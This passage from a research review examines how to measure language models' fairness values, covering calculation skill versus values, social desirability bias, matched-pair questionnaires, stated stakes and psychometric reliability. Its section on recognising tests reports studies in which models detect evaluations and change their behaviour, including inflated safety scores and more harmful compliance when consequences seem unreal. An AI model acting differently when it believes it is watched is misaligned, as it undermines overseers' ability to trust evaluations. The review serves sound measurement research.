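(*P* − *E*) · (*R* − *E*) / |*R* − *E*|²,

cut off at 0 and 1. This measures how far the run has moved from *E* towards *R*.

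The formula gives a score even to a program that ignores both goals and assigns tasks at random. On average, each worker gets the same amount of work, so the company earns about as much as it would with equal pay. Revenue also varies roughly ten times as much as the pay gap between *E* and *R*, so it almost completely determines the score. A rough calculation from the published settings gives the random program an average score of about 0.05, which looks like a strong preference for equality.

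Fish and colleagues therefore report two more scores. Reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores across 18 runs. The random program would get about 0.92, so a high reliability score does not rule out random choices. Competence is the average of two figures from the single-goal runs. When the model is told to maximise revenue, the figure is the revenue it earns as a share of the maximum. When it is told to equalise pay, the figure is 1 minus its pay gap as a share of the largest possible gap. The random program would get about 0.74 for competence. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 0.71, so its score of 0.33 on the main scale is almost no evidence about its values.

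The other 15 models had competence scores of at least 0.92. Simple rules that plan only one round at a time also score above 0.90, so this standard is less demanding than it sounds. Passing also doesn't prove that a model used its skill when it had both goals. Fish and colleagues therefore measured how close each two-goal run came to the best available combinations of revenue and equality, and the results agreed closely with the competence scores (*R*² = 0.87).

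Competent models were not always reliable. GPT-5 had a competence of 0.98 and a reliability of 0.77, and Claude 4.1 Opus had 0.97 and 0.65. Both could achieve either goal almost perfectly but balanced the two differently from run to run. Claude 4.5 Opus had 0.98 on both measures, so its score of 0.01 is good evidence that it consistently leaned towards equal pay in this task.

GPT-4o scored 0.07 here with a competence of 0.92, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.16 with a competence of 0.95. Neither model could find the allocation that gives each person 45 in Problem 6, but both kept pay fairly equal in the company. There, a model can give the largest task to whoever has earned least and correct a bad round later. This supports the view that difficulty with calculation limited the models in Hosseini and Khanna's problems. But the company prompt named equal pay as a goal, so the models didn't have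 to come up with it.

### A procedure for separating the two

The following procedure uses four tests, each in a new conversation unless it says otherwise.

1. Test the skills. Give the model a finished division and ask what each person's share is worth to them. Then ask for the most equal division, the one that is best for the worst-off person and the one with the greatest total, without the word "fair". A short program can list every possible division of a small problem and grade the answers.
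2. Ask for the fairest division and let the model answer freely. Extract the division with a second prompt, so that the required format doesn't influence the choice.
3. Offer a menu containing the model's own free answer and the option each principle ranks first. Print each person's value beside every option, leave out the names of principles and shuffle the order. Repeat the menu without the values to see how much the arithmetic affected the choice.
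4. Return to the conversation from the second test, show the model what each person would get under its division, and ask whether it wants to keep it.

If the model fails the first test on a criterion, the researcher should use smaller problems until it succeeds almost every time. If that isn't possible, only the menu with printed values provides much evidence about that criterion. Most confusion between values and calculation errors arises when the model's free answers are unequal.

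| Finds equality when told to | Choice from the menu with values | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always | Unequal | The model prefers another division to the equal one |
| Almost always | Equal | The menu changed its aim, so neither answer is the obvious one to report |
| Rarely | Equal | A calculation error may explain the free answers |
| Rarely | Unequal | The free answers say little, but the menu counts against equality |

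In the second row, the model can find the equal division but doesn't propose it, then picks it from a menu. The researcher should report both results and add a menu option that is slightly unequal but better for everyone. This would show whether the model favors equality itself or picked the equal division just because its three numbers matched.

The problems should also differ in how much people lose under an equal division. In Problem 7, the equal division is also the maximin division and wastes nothing, while in Problem 6 it leaves everyone worse off than they could be. A model that chooses the equal division in Problem 7 and 48, 60 and 52 in Problem 6 may simply be following maximin.

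### What stronger reasoning could overturn

The four models that Hosseini and Khanna tested and the three that Cookson and colleagues tested all date from 2024. The earlier version of Cookson and colleagues' study left out o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because it cost too much to run. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between generated and selected answers with models released in 2026. Han and colleagues included a 2026 model, but they asked for first-person judgements of a share the model had already received, so it didn't have to search for a division.

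The results that depend on failed searches are the least likely to hold for current models. These models can prove difficult theorems, so they should be able to check 81 divisions if given enough tokens to reason. They should also be able to equalise when told to, and their envy scores should be much higher when the prompt asks for low envy. If a current model still never proposes 45 each in Problem 6, its answer, unlike GPT-4o's, will be evidence about its distributive values.

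Better calculation is less likely to remove the differences between models. In the company scenario, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 4.5 Opus both had a competence of 0.98, but Gemini scored 0.69 and Claude scored 0.01. There is also no reason to expect stronger reasoning to stop the word "fair" from changing how a model treats a criterion, since a model can calculate perfectly and still interpret the request differently.

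GPT-4o's preference for equality on menus could reflect a value or a calculation error. A stronger model will work out that 48, 60 and 52 is better for all three people than 45 each, and may then choose equality less often than GPT-4o did. Someone comparing only the two models' menu choices might conclude that the newer one had a weaker preference for equality, when the older one may just not have added up the values.

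## Answers chosen because they look good

A respondent who makes no calculation errors may still choose $50 each only because people approve of that answer. In people, social desirability bias is a gap between private and reported attitudes. Someone might tell an interviewer that Ana and Ben should get equal pay, then vote against equal pay in a secret ballot. The ballot gives the researcher some evidence of the person's private attitude.

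### What the bias could mean for a model

A language model cannot answer anonymously, and its developer has usually trained it to give answers that people rate highly. A bias toward answers that look good could therefore mean several things.

| Possible meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model shifts its answers when it recognises a test | The same question gets a different answer when the researcher adds or removes signs of a test |
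| The model's answers differ from its other behaviour | The model states one principle in a questionnaire and follows another elsewhere |
| The approved answer is simply the value that training produced | None from a questionnaire, because a model that sincerely held the value would give the same answers |

Researchers can test for a shift and for a gap, but they can't test the last possibility with more questions, and it may not be a bias at all. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) asked models to choose how many decisions in every 100 they could make without human review. Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. Its stated reason was, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." Its developer would presumably approve, but that doesn't make the answer insincere. If the model answers the same way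 in every setting and acts on those answers, there is no discrepancy to call a bias.

To partly separate answers chosen for approval from answers based on principle, a researcher could add to the prompt that the reader admires people who choose the larger total, and leave the facts about Ana and Ben unchanged. If the model switches from $50 each to $80 and $40, it is probably responding to the reader. If it stays with $50 each, its answer may reflect a principle or the norms of society at large. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* distinguishes following such norms from mirroring a particular user's beliefs, which it calls sycophancy.

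### Early evidence from personality tests

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item test of five personality traits. Models rated each item from 1 to 5. The researchers varied how many items appeared in one prompt and started a new session for each batch, so earlier batches were never in the model's context. GPT-4's scores changed with the number of items per prompt.

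| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Scores on every trait moved in the direction people admire, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. An average person who moved that far would be ahead of almost nine in ten people. The other models' scores shifted too, though often by much less. Going from one to ten items per prompt shifted scores by 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku.

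Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognizing the test. When given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from prompts containing a single item, where telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once. Earlier items in the prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation.

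A habit of agreeing can't by itself explain the shift in GPT-4's scores. The researchers reworded every item so that agreement meant less of the trait. If GPT-4 had merely agreed more often in long prompts, its scores for the four admired traits should then have fallen. The shift shrank to 0.54 standard deviations, about half its usual size, but did not reverse. Paraphrasing the items and shuffling their order made little difference.

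The experiment shows that context changed GPT-4's answers, but it doesn't show whether the single-item answers were more sincere than the others. Four of the five single-item scores are close to 3, the middle of the scale, so GPT-4 may have given noncommittal answers until it had more context. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, says he suspects that the behaviour comes from training text and training on human feedback, although nobody trained the models to answer personality surveys this way.

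The effect extends beyond personality to health. *Social Desirability Bias in Large Language Models Completing Health Screening Questionnaires* (O'Malley, 2026) tested four OpenAI models from 2024 on questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. The models' answers indicated better health when they were given a whole questionnaire than when they were given one item at a time, by up to 1.3 human standard deviations.

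The same design works for fairness questions if the researcher adds two controls. The invented results below show how often a model chooses to give two people $50 each rather than $80 to one and $40 to the other.

| Version of the question | Chose $50 each |
|---|---|
| Alone | 62% |
| After 19 questions about geography | 64% |
| After 19 questions about fairness | 81% |
| Alone, introduced as part of a survey of the model's values | 79% |

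The geography questions show that a long prompt has little effect by itself. The labelled version rules out the explanation that the model was only staying consistent with earlier answers. Together, these results suggest that the model gives more egalitarian answers when it takes the question to be about its values. The label should avoid the word "fairness", which could change how the model interprets the question.

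### Questionnaires against realistic replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared questionnaire answers with a measure closer to ordinary use. They took 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked many of the replies to particular values or personality traits by checking which people said a reply resembled their own thinking. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each reply was for eight open models. They then scored each value by averaging the log-probabilities of the replies linked to it, weighting every request equally.

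They then ranked ten basic values, such as benevolence and power, by these scores and by the models' questionnaire answers. Two versions of the questionnaire gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlations between the probabilities and the two questionnaires were only 0.31 and 0.28, and they varied widely between models. With the longer questionnaire, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

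A low correlation may come from noise in the probabilities rather than from models choosing answers that look good. The probabilities of replies linked to the same value were hardly more alike than those of replies grouped at random. A ranking built from such scores could correlate weakly with any questionnaire, even one answered honestly. Song and colleagues do show that the replies carry some information about values, since people's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with. The comparison also uses replies written in advance, so it doesn't show what the models would have written themselves.

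Song and colleagues got better evidence when they tried to disguise the questionnaires. Models easily identified which value or trait an ordinary item measured, but their accuracy was close to chance with the realistic replies. The researchers therefore rewrote 84 items to make what they measured less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

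If a model answers consistently only because it recognises what an item measures, disguising the items should make its answers less consistent. Song and colleagues measured consistency as the share of variation in scores explained by the trait or value each item was meant to measure. When the items were disguised, the share for personality fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. The share for values fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance. The disguise was only partial, since models could still identify many of the traits and values being measured.

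Poorer items alone are unlikely to explain the drop in consistency after the rewriting, because agreement between the questionnaires and the realistic replies rose. Training also seems to matter. In four pairs of models, the versions trained to follow instructions gave more consistent answers about values than those without that training (61% against 42%), but this difference disappeared with the disguised items.

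None of the ten values is a distributive principle, so fairness items need their own test. The rating item "A fair society looks after its worst-off members first" makes its purpose obvious. A disguised version could be "If the school could afford only one bus, I would keep the route for four children who can't get there any other way, and cancel the one for thirty who could walk." A model that strongly agrees with the first statement and rejects the second may have endorsed a phrase without accepting what the principle would take from others. Its answers may instead reflect a judgment that it is worse for thirty children to walk a long way than for four to miss school, so one such item isn't enough.

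### Recognising a test

Newer models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models. They scored each model by the probability that a random test transcript would look more like a test to it than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of three companies' model families, the newest model did best. The tests included surveys of opinions and values, but only about ten transcripts from each survey.

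These scores measure an ability that a model may have without using. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether each transcript came from a test, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what models would detect unprompted. The wording of the question also mattered. On some benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that a transcript came from a test suite, but almost never that its purpose was to measure performance.

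Searching a model's output for remarks such as "this looks like a test" is an unreliable alternative. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of test recognition inside six open models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished prompts mentioning a real user from prompts mentioning an evaluator, and used it to separate real chats from benchmark questions. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7 on the measure that Li and colleagues used. Yet on an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of test awareness, and internal scores barely predicted which prompts would produce remarks about being tested. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, so some of the separation may reflect those differences rather than test recognition.

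Written remarks about being tested are also rare elsewhere. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of their reasoning traces under every condition. The absence of such remarks in a fairness study is therefore only weak evidence that the models did not treat the task as a test.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's answers. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted the internal activity of open models to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed the models' behaviour on safety tasks, though the effect differed between models. Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem note that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when no real consequences seem to follow. By contrast,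 *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test refused more often and got inflated safety scores.

These experiments concern safety, and the results might differ for questions about fairness. With an open model, a researcher could test this by applying the same adjustment while asking about Ana and Ben. With a closed model, the researcher could present the same division as a numbered survey question and as a message from a café owner who needs to split the week's tips. Separate copies of the model could then judge how much each version resembles a test. If both versions state the same facts and the model divides more equally in the more test-like version across many such pairs, a plausible cause is that it recognizes the test.

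### Remedies from surveys of people

Survey researchers have several ways to reduce social desirability bias or detect it. Most rely on features of human respondents that models lack.

A desirability scale consists of flattering statements that are almost certainly false of any person, such as "I have never taken more than my share." A person who agrees with many of them is probably exaggerating in other answers too. A model can agree truthfully, because it has never eaten a meal or earned a wage, or it can agree on behalf of an imagined person. The scale therefore makes little sense for a model's default answers.

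In a list experiment, people in one group see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in another group see the same three and a sensitive one, such as "Some people deserve to stay poor." If the average counts are 1.6 and 1.9, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer. *Hidden Topics* (2026) proposes using this method with language models. The method requires that the extra statement doesn't affect answers to the others and that respondents report their counts truthfully.

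A list experiment needs many answers, but researchers can easily collect them from a model. If counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, 100 answers per group give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and 5,000 reduce it to about 3. However, if a model always agrees with exactly two of the harmless statements, a count of three reveals that it agrees with the sensitive one. A model can also leave the sensitive statement out of its count because it recognises it as sensitive. A list experiment is therefore worth running as another answer format. Some versions can include a fourth harmless statement to check that longer lists don't disturb the counting. If the result differs from the direct answer, the researcher still doesn't know which is sincere.

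Randomised response, which *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) traces to Warner in 1965, protects people by adding chance to their answers, so that no single "yes" proves anything about the person who gave it. Suppose each person secretly rolls a die, says "no" on a 1, says "yes" on a 6, and otherwise tells the truth. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 5/6, and anyone else does so with probability 1/6. If 40% of people say "yes", the share whose true answer is yes is (0.40 − 1/6) / (5/6 − 1/6), or 35%.

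This method makes even less sense for a model. If the researcher puts the die roll in the prompt, the roll isn't secret. If the model has to imagine a roll, the researcher can't know that each number comes up equally often, as the formula requires. The method also works by relieving a fear of exposure, and there is little reason to assume that a model has this fear.

Options matched for desirability are the most promising remedy, because they don't depend on secrecy. If two statements sound equally good, choosing one over the other doesn't make a better impression. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* tested this with nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each played 50 characters with assigned personalities and answered twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The researchers measured the effect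 as the average change in a trait score divided by the standard deviation of those changes.

With ordinary ratings, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the admired direction, but only four did when the models compared matched pairs of statements. The matched pairs recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less accurately, though most correlations with the true profiles stayed above 0.5. Part of that loss in accuracy may come from having fewer answers, since the same 60 statements produced 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

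This experiment shows how easily a model can fake its answers in each format, but not that a model was faking before anyone asked it to. If a fairness study uses the same two instructions and the answers don't change, either the format makes faking difficult or the "honest" answers were already the most flattering ones available.

### Scoring the comparisons

Matched pairs create a scoring problem. Suppose a questionnaire pairs statements about five principles and gives one point to the principle chosen in each pair. The points always add up to the number of pairs, so a respondent who cares strongly about all five gets the same total as one who barely cares about any. A high score for need also leaves fewer points for the other principles, so comparing two respondents' scores for need can be misleading.

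Thurstonian scoring avoids this by estimating how strongly each statement appeals to a respondent. In the version that the study used, the appeal of a statement is *aθ*, where *θ* is the respondent's strength on the trait and *a* is how closely the statement reflects that trait. For a simple choice between two statements, the log-odds of choosing the right-hand one are

(appeal of right − appeal of left) / √2 − *κ*,

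where *κ* is a threshold specific to the pair. If the right-hand statement has an appeal of 1.2 and the left-hand one 0.4, and *κ* is 0, the respondent chooses the right-hand one 64% of the time. If the left-hand statement also sounds nicer, so that *κ* is 1, the figure falls to 39%.

The threshold can account for a difference in desirability that affects all respondents equally, but researchers can estimate the threshold only by comparing many respondents, such as the study's 50 characters. When a single model answers as itself, the same choices can result from a strong principle or from a flattering statement. Researchers who want to measure a model's default values need to match the statements carefully for desirability, or estimate the thresholds from a large group of people or models and assume they also apply to the model under test.

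### A matched pair of fairness statements

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model prioritizes the worst-off or the greatest total. The invented ratings below show, on a scale from 1 to 9, how well each statement would reflect on a person who made it.

| Statement | Principle | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic with extra money should help its worst-off patients first. | Priority to the worst-off | 7.8 |
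| A clinic with extra money should make its worst-off patients wait if others would benefit more. | Greatest total | 4.1 |
| A clinic with extra money should use it where it will improve patients' health the most. | Greatest total | 7.7 |

The top and middle statements make a poor pair because a respondent who wants to sound kind has an obvious choice. The top and bottom statements differ by only 0.1, which is within the 0.18 limit the personality study used on the same scale.

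To build such a pair, the researcher should draft several statements of each principle and have people rate them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as raters and checked their ratings against human norms, but both were also among the nine models tested, so using other models as raters would be safer. The researcher should present each pair in both orders and confirm, in separate conversations, that the model can identify which principle each statement expresses.

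The pair also needs a fact that puts the principles in conflict, because helping the worst-off patients may also do the most good. The prompt could add that the money would give either the sickest patient two more years of good health or three healthier patients a total of six more years.

If a model chooses the worst-off statement 95% of the time against the middle statement but only 50% of the time against the bottom one, the wording explains much of its apparent priority for the worst-off. If it still chooses the worst-off statement 90% of the time in the matched pair, the statement's pleasant sound is unlikely to be the reason.

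Matching can go too far if forcing two fairness principles to have equal ratings removes some of the moral difference that the question is about. Being talkative is different from being admired, but people may admire a fairness principle because they think it is right. It is therefore better to ask raters how kind and reasonable the speaker sounds than whether they agree. Researchers should also report the results for the unmatched wording.

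### Answers that cost nothing

A generous answer to a hypothetical question costs the respondent nothing. In a dictator game with $100, a person may want to keep the money but feel uncomfortable about giving less than half. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory in which this discomfort grows with the distance from an equal split and with the person's tendency to follow rules. A simple version gives the person a satisfaction of

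*s*(100 − *x*) − *c*(50 − *x*)²,

where *x* is the amount given away, *c* is the strength of the discomfort, and *s* is 1 if the money is real and 0 if it is imaginary. The best choice is *x* = 50 − *s*/(2*c*). With real money, a person whose *c* is 1/60 gives $20, and one whose *c* is 1/20 gives $40. With imaginary money, both give $50. The hypothetical question hides the difference between them completely. Actual people probably differ less neatly, since they can imagine wanting the money.

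Evidence from people supports the view that real payment changes choices, though much of it concerns risk. Mikaelson and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which people became more cautious as the stakes rose, especially when the money was real. On fairness, people in the hypothetical Barcelona games described earlier sometimes showed more aversion to inequality than people in paid games did. Researchers can't use either result to correct a model's answers.

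A model has nothing to lose, so *s* is arguably zero whatever the prompt says. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models often strongly favoured fairness in dictator games, but that the system prompt had a significant effect. An equal split in such a game is therefore weak evidence of generosity.

Impartial spectators give up nothing even when the money is real, so the formula doesn't apply to them, but their decisions can still harm someone. In the costly version of Almås and colleagues' experiment, equalising pay destroyed $2 that a real worker could have had. In a hypothetical version, nobody loses the $2, so a respondent can choose equality to look good without causing any waste. Spectators' answers may therefore also look more egalitarian when no real money is at stake.

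### Telling a model that the stakes are real

An obvious remedy is to tell the model that its answer will have consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues tried this with nine models. Each model chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average, and the researchers found the guaranteed amount at which it switched between the two. They then added a short explanation that the tokens would determine how much extra computing power an AI system would get, how strongly its later responses would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person would receive, at $10 a token.

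Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences, the exception being GPT-5.6. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious when the tokens affected an AI system, but not when they became money for a person, where it was already cautious.

Stating the consequences often changes the models' answers, but that doesn't mean the models believed the statement. Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether the models treated any of the decisions as real. A model may become more cautious because careful language usually accompanies serious decisions in its training text. GPT-5.6's answers didn't change, perhaps because it treated the consequences as unreal, or perhaps because it calculated the average payoff regardless of what the tokens could buy.

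Stating consequences can also introduce a new bias. *Context Over Content* (2026) added one sentence about consequences to the instructions of models judging other text. The researchers expected judges to become stricter when told that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users, but they became more lenient. Adding high stakes to a fairness question could likewise make the approved answer more attractive, which would worsen the problem the stakes were meant to solve.

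A researcher can still measure how much such a statement matters. They could ask the question about Ana and Ben with no mention of payment, with a statement that the two are imaginary, and with a statement that two real workers will receive the chosen amounts. A fourth version would mention money without attaching any consequence to the answer, to check whether the extra sentence alone changes the answer. The researcher should also vary the size of the payment. Wang and colleagues included versions of their budget questions with no mention of a reward and with stakes 10, 100 and 1,000 times as large.

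The researcher should also give a separate copy of the model the same prompt and ask whether anyone will actually receive the money. If it answers no, the attempt to create real stakes has failed, whatever the model chose. If it answers yes, it may only be repeating the prompt. Paying two workers according to a randomly selected answer would make the prompt's statement true, but the model's only evidence would still be the researcher's statement.

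## Testing whether the answers are consistent and form a scale

To measure an attitude such as support for equality, psychologists usually write several statements about it and check whether people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. If so, the statements may form a scale, meaning that the answers can be added up into a single score. Psychologists developed these checks for groups of people, and some of the checks give meaningless results when every answer comes from the same language model.

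### A scale for four principles

*Measuring Attitudes Toward Distributive Justice* (Hülle, Liebig and May, 2018) introduced the Basic Social Justice Orientations scale. The scale covers equality, need, desert (which the paper calls equity) and entitlement, the principle that people of higher status should get more. SOEP's *Basic Social Justice Orientations Scale*, a guide from a long-running German household survey, lists the eight statements of the short version. The table shortens them slightly.

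| Principle | "It is just if..." | "It is just if..." |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | all people have the same living conditions | everyone gets an equal share of income and wealth |
| Need | society takes care of the poor and needy | people caring for children or dependent relatives get special support |
| Desert | hard-working people earn more than others | people receive only what they have earned by their own efforts |
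| Entitlement | members of respectable families have certain advantages | people higher up in society have better living conditions |

In 2018 and 2019, the European Social Survey asked 49,519 people in 29 countries to rate their agreement with one statement for each principle on a five-point scale. *Basic social justice orientations* (Adriaans and Fourré, 2022) examines the quality of their answers. Average agreement was 3.96 for desert, 3.89 for need, 3.39 for equality and 2.16 for entitlement. Few people skipped the questions, except in Bulgaria, where 17.8% gave no answer about entitlement.

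People can agree with both need and desert without contradicting themselves. Van Hootegem (2022), in *Balancing equality, equity and need*, distinguishes theories that apply one principle to every distribution from theories that allow several principles to be just at once. The scale follows the second approach, so each principle gets its own score. The validation studies described below all surveyed people and show how the checks work with many separate respondents.

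### Repeating and rewording the questions

Test-retest reliability is the stability of answers when the same respondents answer the same questions again. Adriaans and Fourré used an online panel in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia whose members answered the four questions in mid-2017 and again about half a year later. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.65, depending on the country and the principle.

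These figures are low by the usual standards, but a low coefficient can result from consensus as well as from careless answers. In Estonia, 82% of people stayed on the same side of the desert question (agree, disagree or neither), yet the intraclass correlation was only 0.35. Nearly all Estonians agreed that hard workers should earn more, so there were few lasting differences between them to detect. The correlation for the equality question in Britain was higher, at 0.65, even though only 67% of people stayed on the same side.

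Low reliability also limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else. Lin explains that the correlation can't exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. For example, an item with a reliability of 0.35 can't correlate above 0.59 with behaviour, even if the underlying attitude completely determines the behaviour.

Retesting a language model is most useful after an update, since repeating a question at temperature 0 reveals almost nothing. Lin points out that evidence of a model's reliability applies only to the version tested. He also describes a study in which GPT-3.5's personality scores stayed stable for about four months, across two versions, although prompts that assigned it a character could easily shift them.

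Alternate-form reliability is agreement between two versions of a test that are meant to be equivalent. The surveys provide such a pair. The European version of the desert item is "A society is fair when hard-working people earn more than others", and the German survey's is "A society is just when people who work hard earn more than others". With people, the researcher gives both versions to everyone and correlates the scores. A single model provides only one pair of scores, which can't be correlated, so the researcher should report the difference in points between the versions. If a model scores 4.6 for need and 4.2 for desert on one version, and 3.9 and 4.3 on the other, its ranking of the two principles depends on the version used.

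### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items on a scale rise and fall together across respondents. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.70 as acceptable. *Basic Social Justice Orientations scale testing* (Moya, 2018) reanalysed the German data. Its chapter *Dimensionality of the BSJO* gives the correlations between items for 742 employees, and we can use the formula to calculate alphas from them.

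| Principle | Correlation between its two items | Implied alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Need | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Desert | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Entitlement | 0.36 | 0.53 |

None of the principles reaches an alpha of 0.70, partly because each has only two items. Ten desert items with the same weak average correlation of 0.24 would have an alpha of 0.76. A long questionnaire can therefore reach 0.70 even if its items have little in common.

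A researcher should calculate alpha separately for each principle. In the 2019 SOEP survey, about 25,800 people answered four items, one per principle, and alpha was only 0.21. The low alpha is not a defect in the items, because someone who wants equal incomes has no reason to support privileges for respected families. It does mean that averaging the four items into a single "fairness score" would make little sense.

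### Factor analysis

Researchers use factor analysis to find a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would explain why some items correlate. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If two equality items each load 0.8 on the same factor and on no other, their expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. An exploratory analysis derives the factors from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies them in advance, for example four factors with two items each, and tests how well the predicted correlations match the observed ones.

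Liebig, Hülle and May (2016) reported in *Principles of the Just Distribution of Benefits and Burdens* that three German surveys confirmed the expected four factors. In Moya's results for two of those surveys, however, the statistical methods for choosing the number of factors tended to suggest three, with desert and need partly merging. The desert item about hard-working people correlated more strongly with the two need items (0.34 and 0.30) than with the other desert item (0.24).

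A shared factor for desert and need means that Germans who support one principle also tend to support the other, even though the two principles are different. Adriaans and Fourré suggest that broad support for both may reflect Europe's combination of market economies and welfare states. Factors describe how opinions go together in a population, which matters when the "population" is a set of repeated answers from one model.

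### Convergent and discriminant validity

A score has convergent validity if it correlates with measures of related things, and discriminant validity if it correlates only weakly with measures of different things. The original 12-item scale included the statement that people who have gained standing and wealth during their lives should still benefit from them in old age. This entitlement item lacked both kinds of validity. It barely correlated with the other two entitlement items (−0.09 and 0.04) but correlated 0.46 with the statement about hard-working people, probably because respondents read it as a reward for effort. The eight-item version leaves it out.

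Adriaans and Fourré also correlated the four European items with the view that governments should reduce income differences. The correlations were 0.36 for equality, 0.18 for need, 0.06 for desert and −0.17 for entitlement. They had expected a negative correlation for desert. It was negative in seven northern countries, including Sweden and Britain, but positive in 15 others, including Italy and Poland. Someone who believes that hard work should be rewarded may want redistribution where hard work seems to go unrewarded, and oppose it where hard work is already rewarded. A model's views on redistribution are therefore weak evidence about its support for desert unless the researcher also asks what it believes about existing incomes.

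*Measuring public support for distributive justice principles* (2021) tested in Belgium and Germany whether surveys can use one item per principle instead of the longer scale, and Adriaans and Fourré report that it found discrepancies. For instance, the single equality item mentions only income and wealth, so a respondent might reject it and still want equal access to medicine.

### Measurement invariance

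Even a scale that works well in two groups may not allow a comparison between them. Suppose an answer depends on a respondent's support for equality, *θ*, as follows:

answer = *τ* + *λθ* + random error.

The intercept *τ* is the expected answer when *θ* is zero, and the loading *λ* is how much the expected answer rises with each unit of *θ*. Measurement invariance means these quantities are the same in both groups. If only the loadings match, a researcher can compare how the score relates to other variables in each group. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

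Survey researchers routinely check whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in different groups. Nickel and Weber, in *Measurement Invariance and Quality of Attitudes Towards Immigration*, found equal loadings in every European country in their data except Finland, which allows researchers to compare correlations across the others. *Justice Sensitivity Short Scales–8 (JSS-8)*, a questionnaire about sensitivity to injustice, passed a stricter test in Britain and Germany. Its loadings, intercepts and error variances matched, so researchers can compare the two countries' averages.

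Comparisons between people and models may easily fail this test. Suppose *λ* is 0.8 for both, but *τ* is 3.0 for people and 3.8 for models because models agree with statements more readily. A model with *θ* = 0 then gets the same score, 3.8, as a person with *θ* = 1. Someone who compares the model's score with the human average will conclude that the model is unusually egalitarian, although it supports equality no more than the average person does. Researchers also cannot estimate *τ* and *λ* from one respondent, because the estimates depend on how answers vary between respondents with different values of *θ*.

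### A thousand answers from one respondent

Suppose a model agrees with the first need statement in 700 of 1,000 separate conversations. The standard formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That margin applies to how often this version of the model would agree with this wording at this temperature, not to other wordings or other models. Lin lists treating 1,000 outputs as 1,000 independent participants among the common statistical errors in this field. The outputs may be independent draws from one model's range of answers, but they all come from the same network with the same training.

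Treating runs as respondents can also make alpha meaningless. Suppose a model is asked each equality item in a separate conversation, and answers 4 in 80% of runs and 5 in the rest. A 5 on the first item doesn't make a 5 on the second more likely, so the correlation between the items is about zero, and so is alpha, even though the model's views are quite definite. At temperature 0, all runs are identical, so the formula for alpha divides zero by zero.

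Asking all the questions in one conversation can cause the opposite problem. A program that has no views but can tell which items belong together could pick a random number for the first equality item and repeat it for the second, then do the same for need, desert and entitlement. Across many runs, every principle would have an alpha of 1, and a factor analysis would find four perfectly separate factors.

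Researchers have three main ways to decide what counts as a respondent.

| What counts as a respondent | Source of the variation | What a high alpha shows | What the factors describe |
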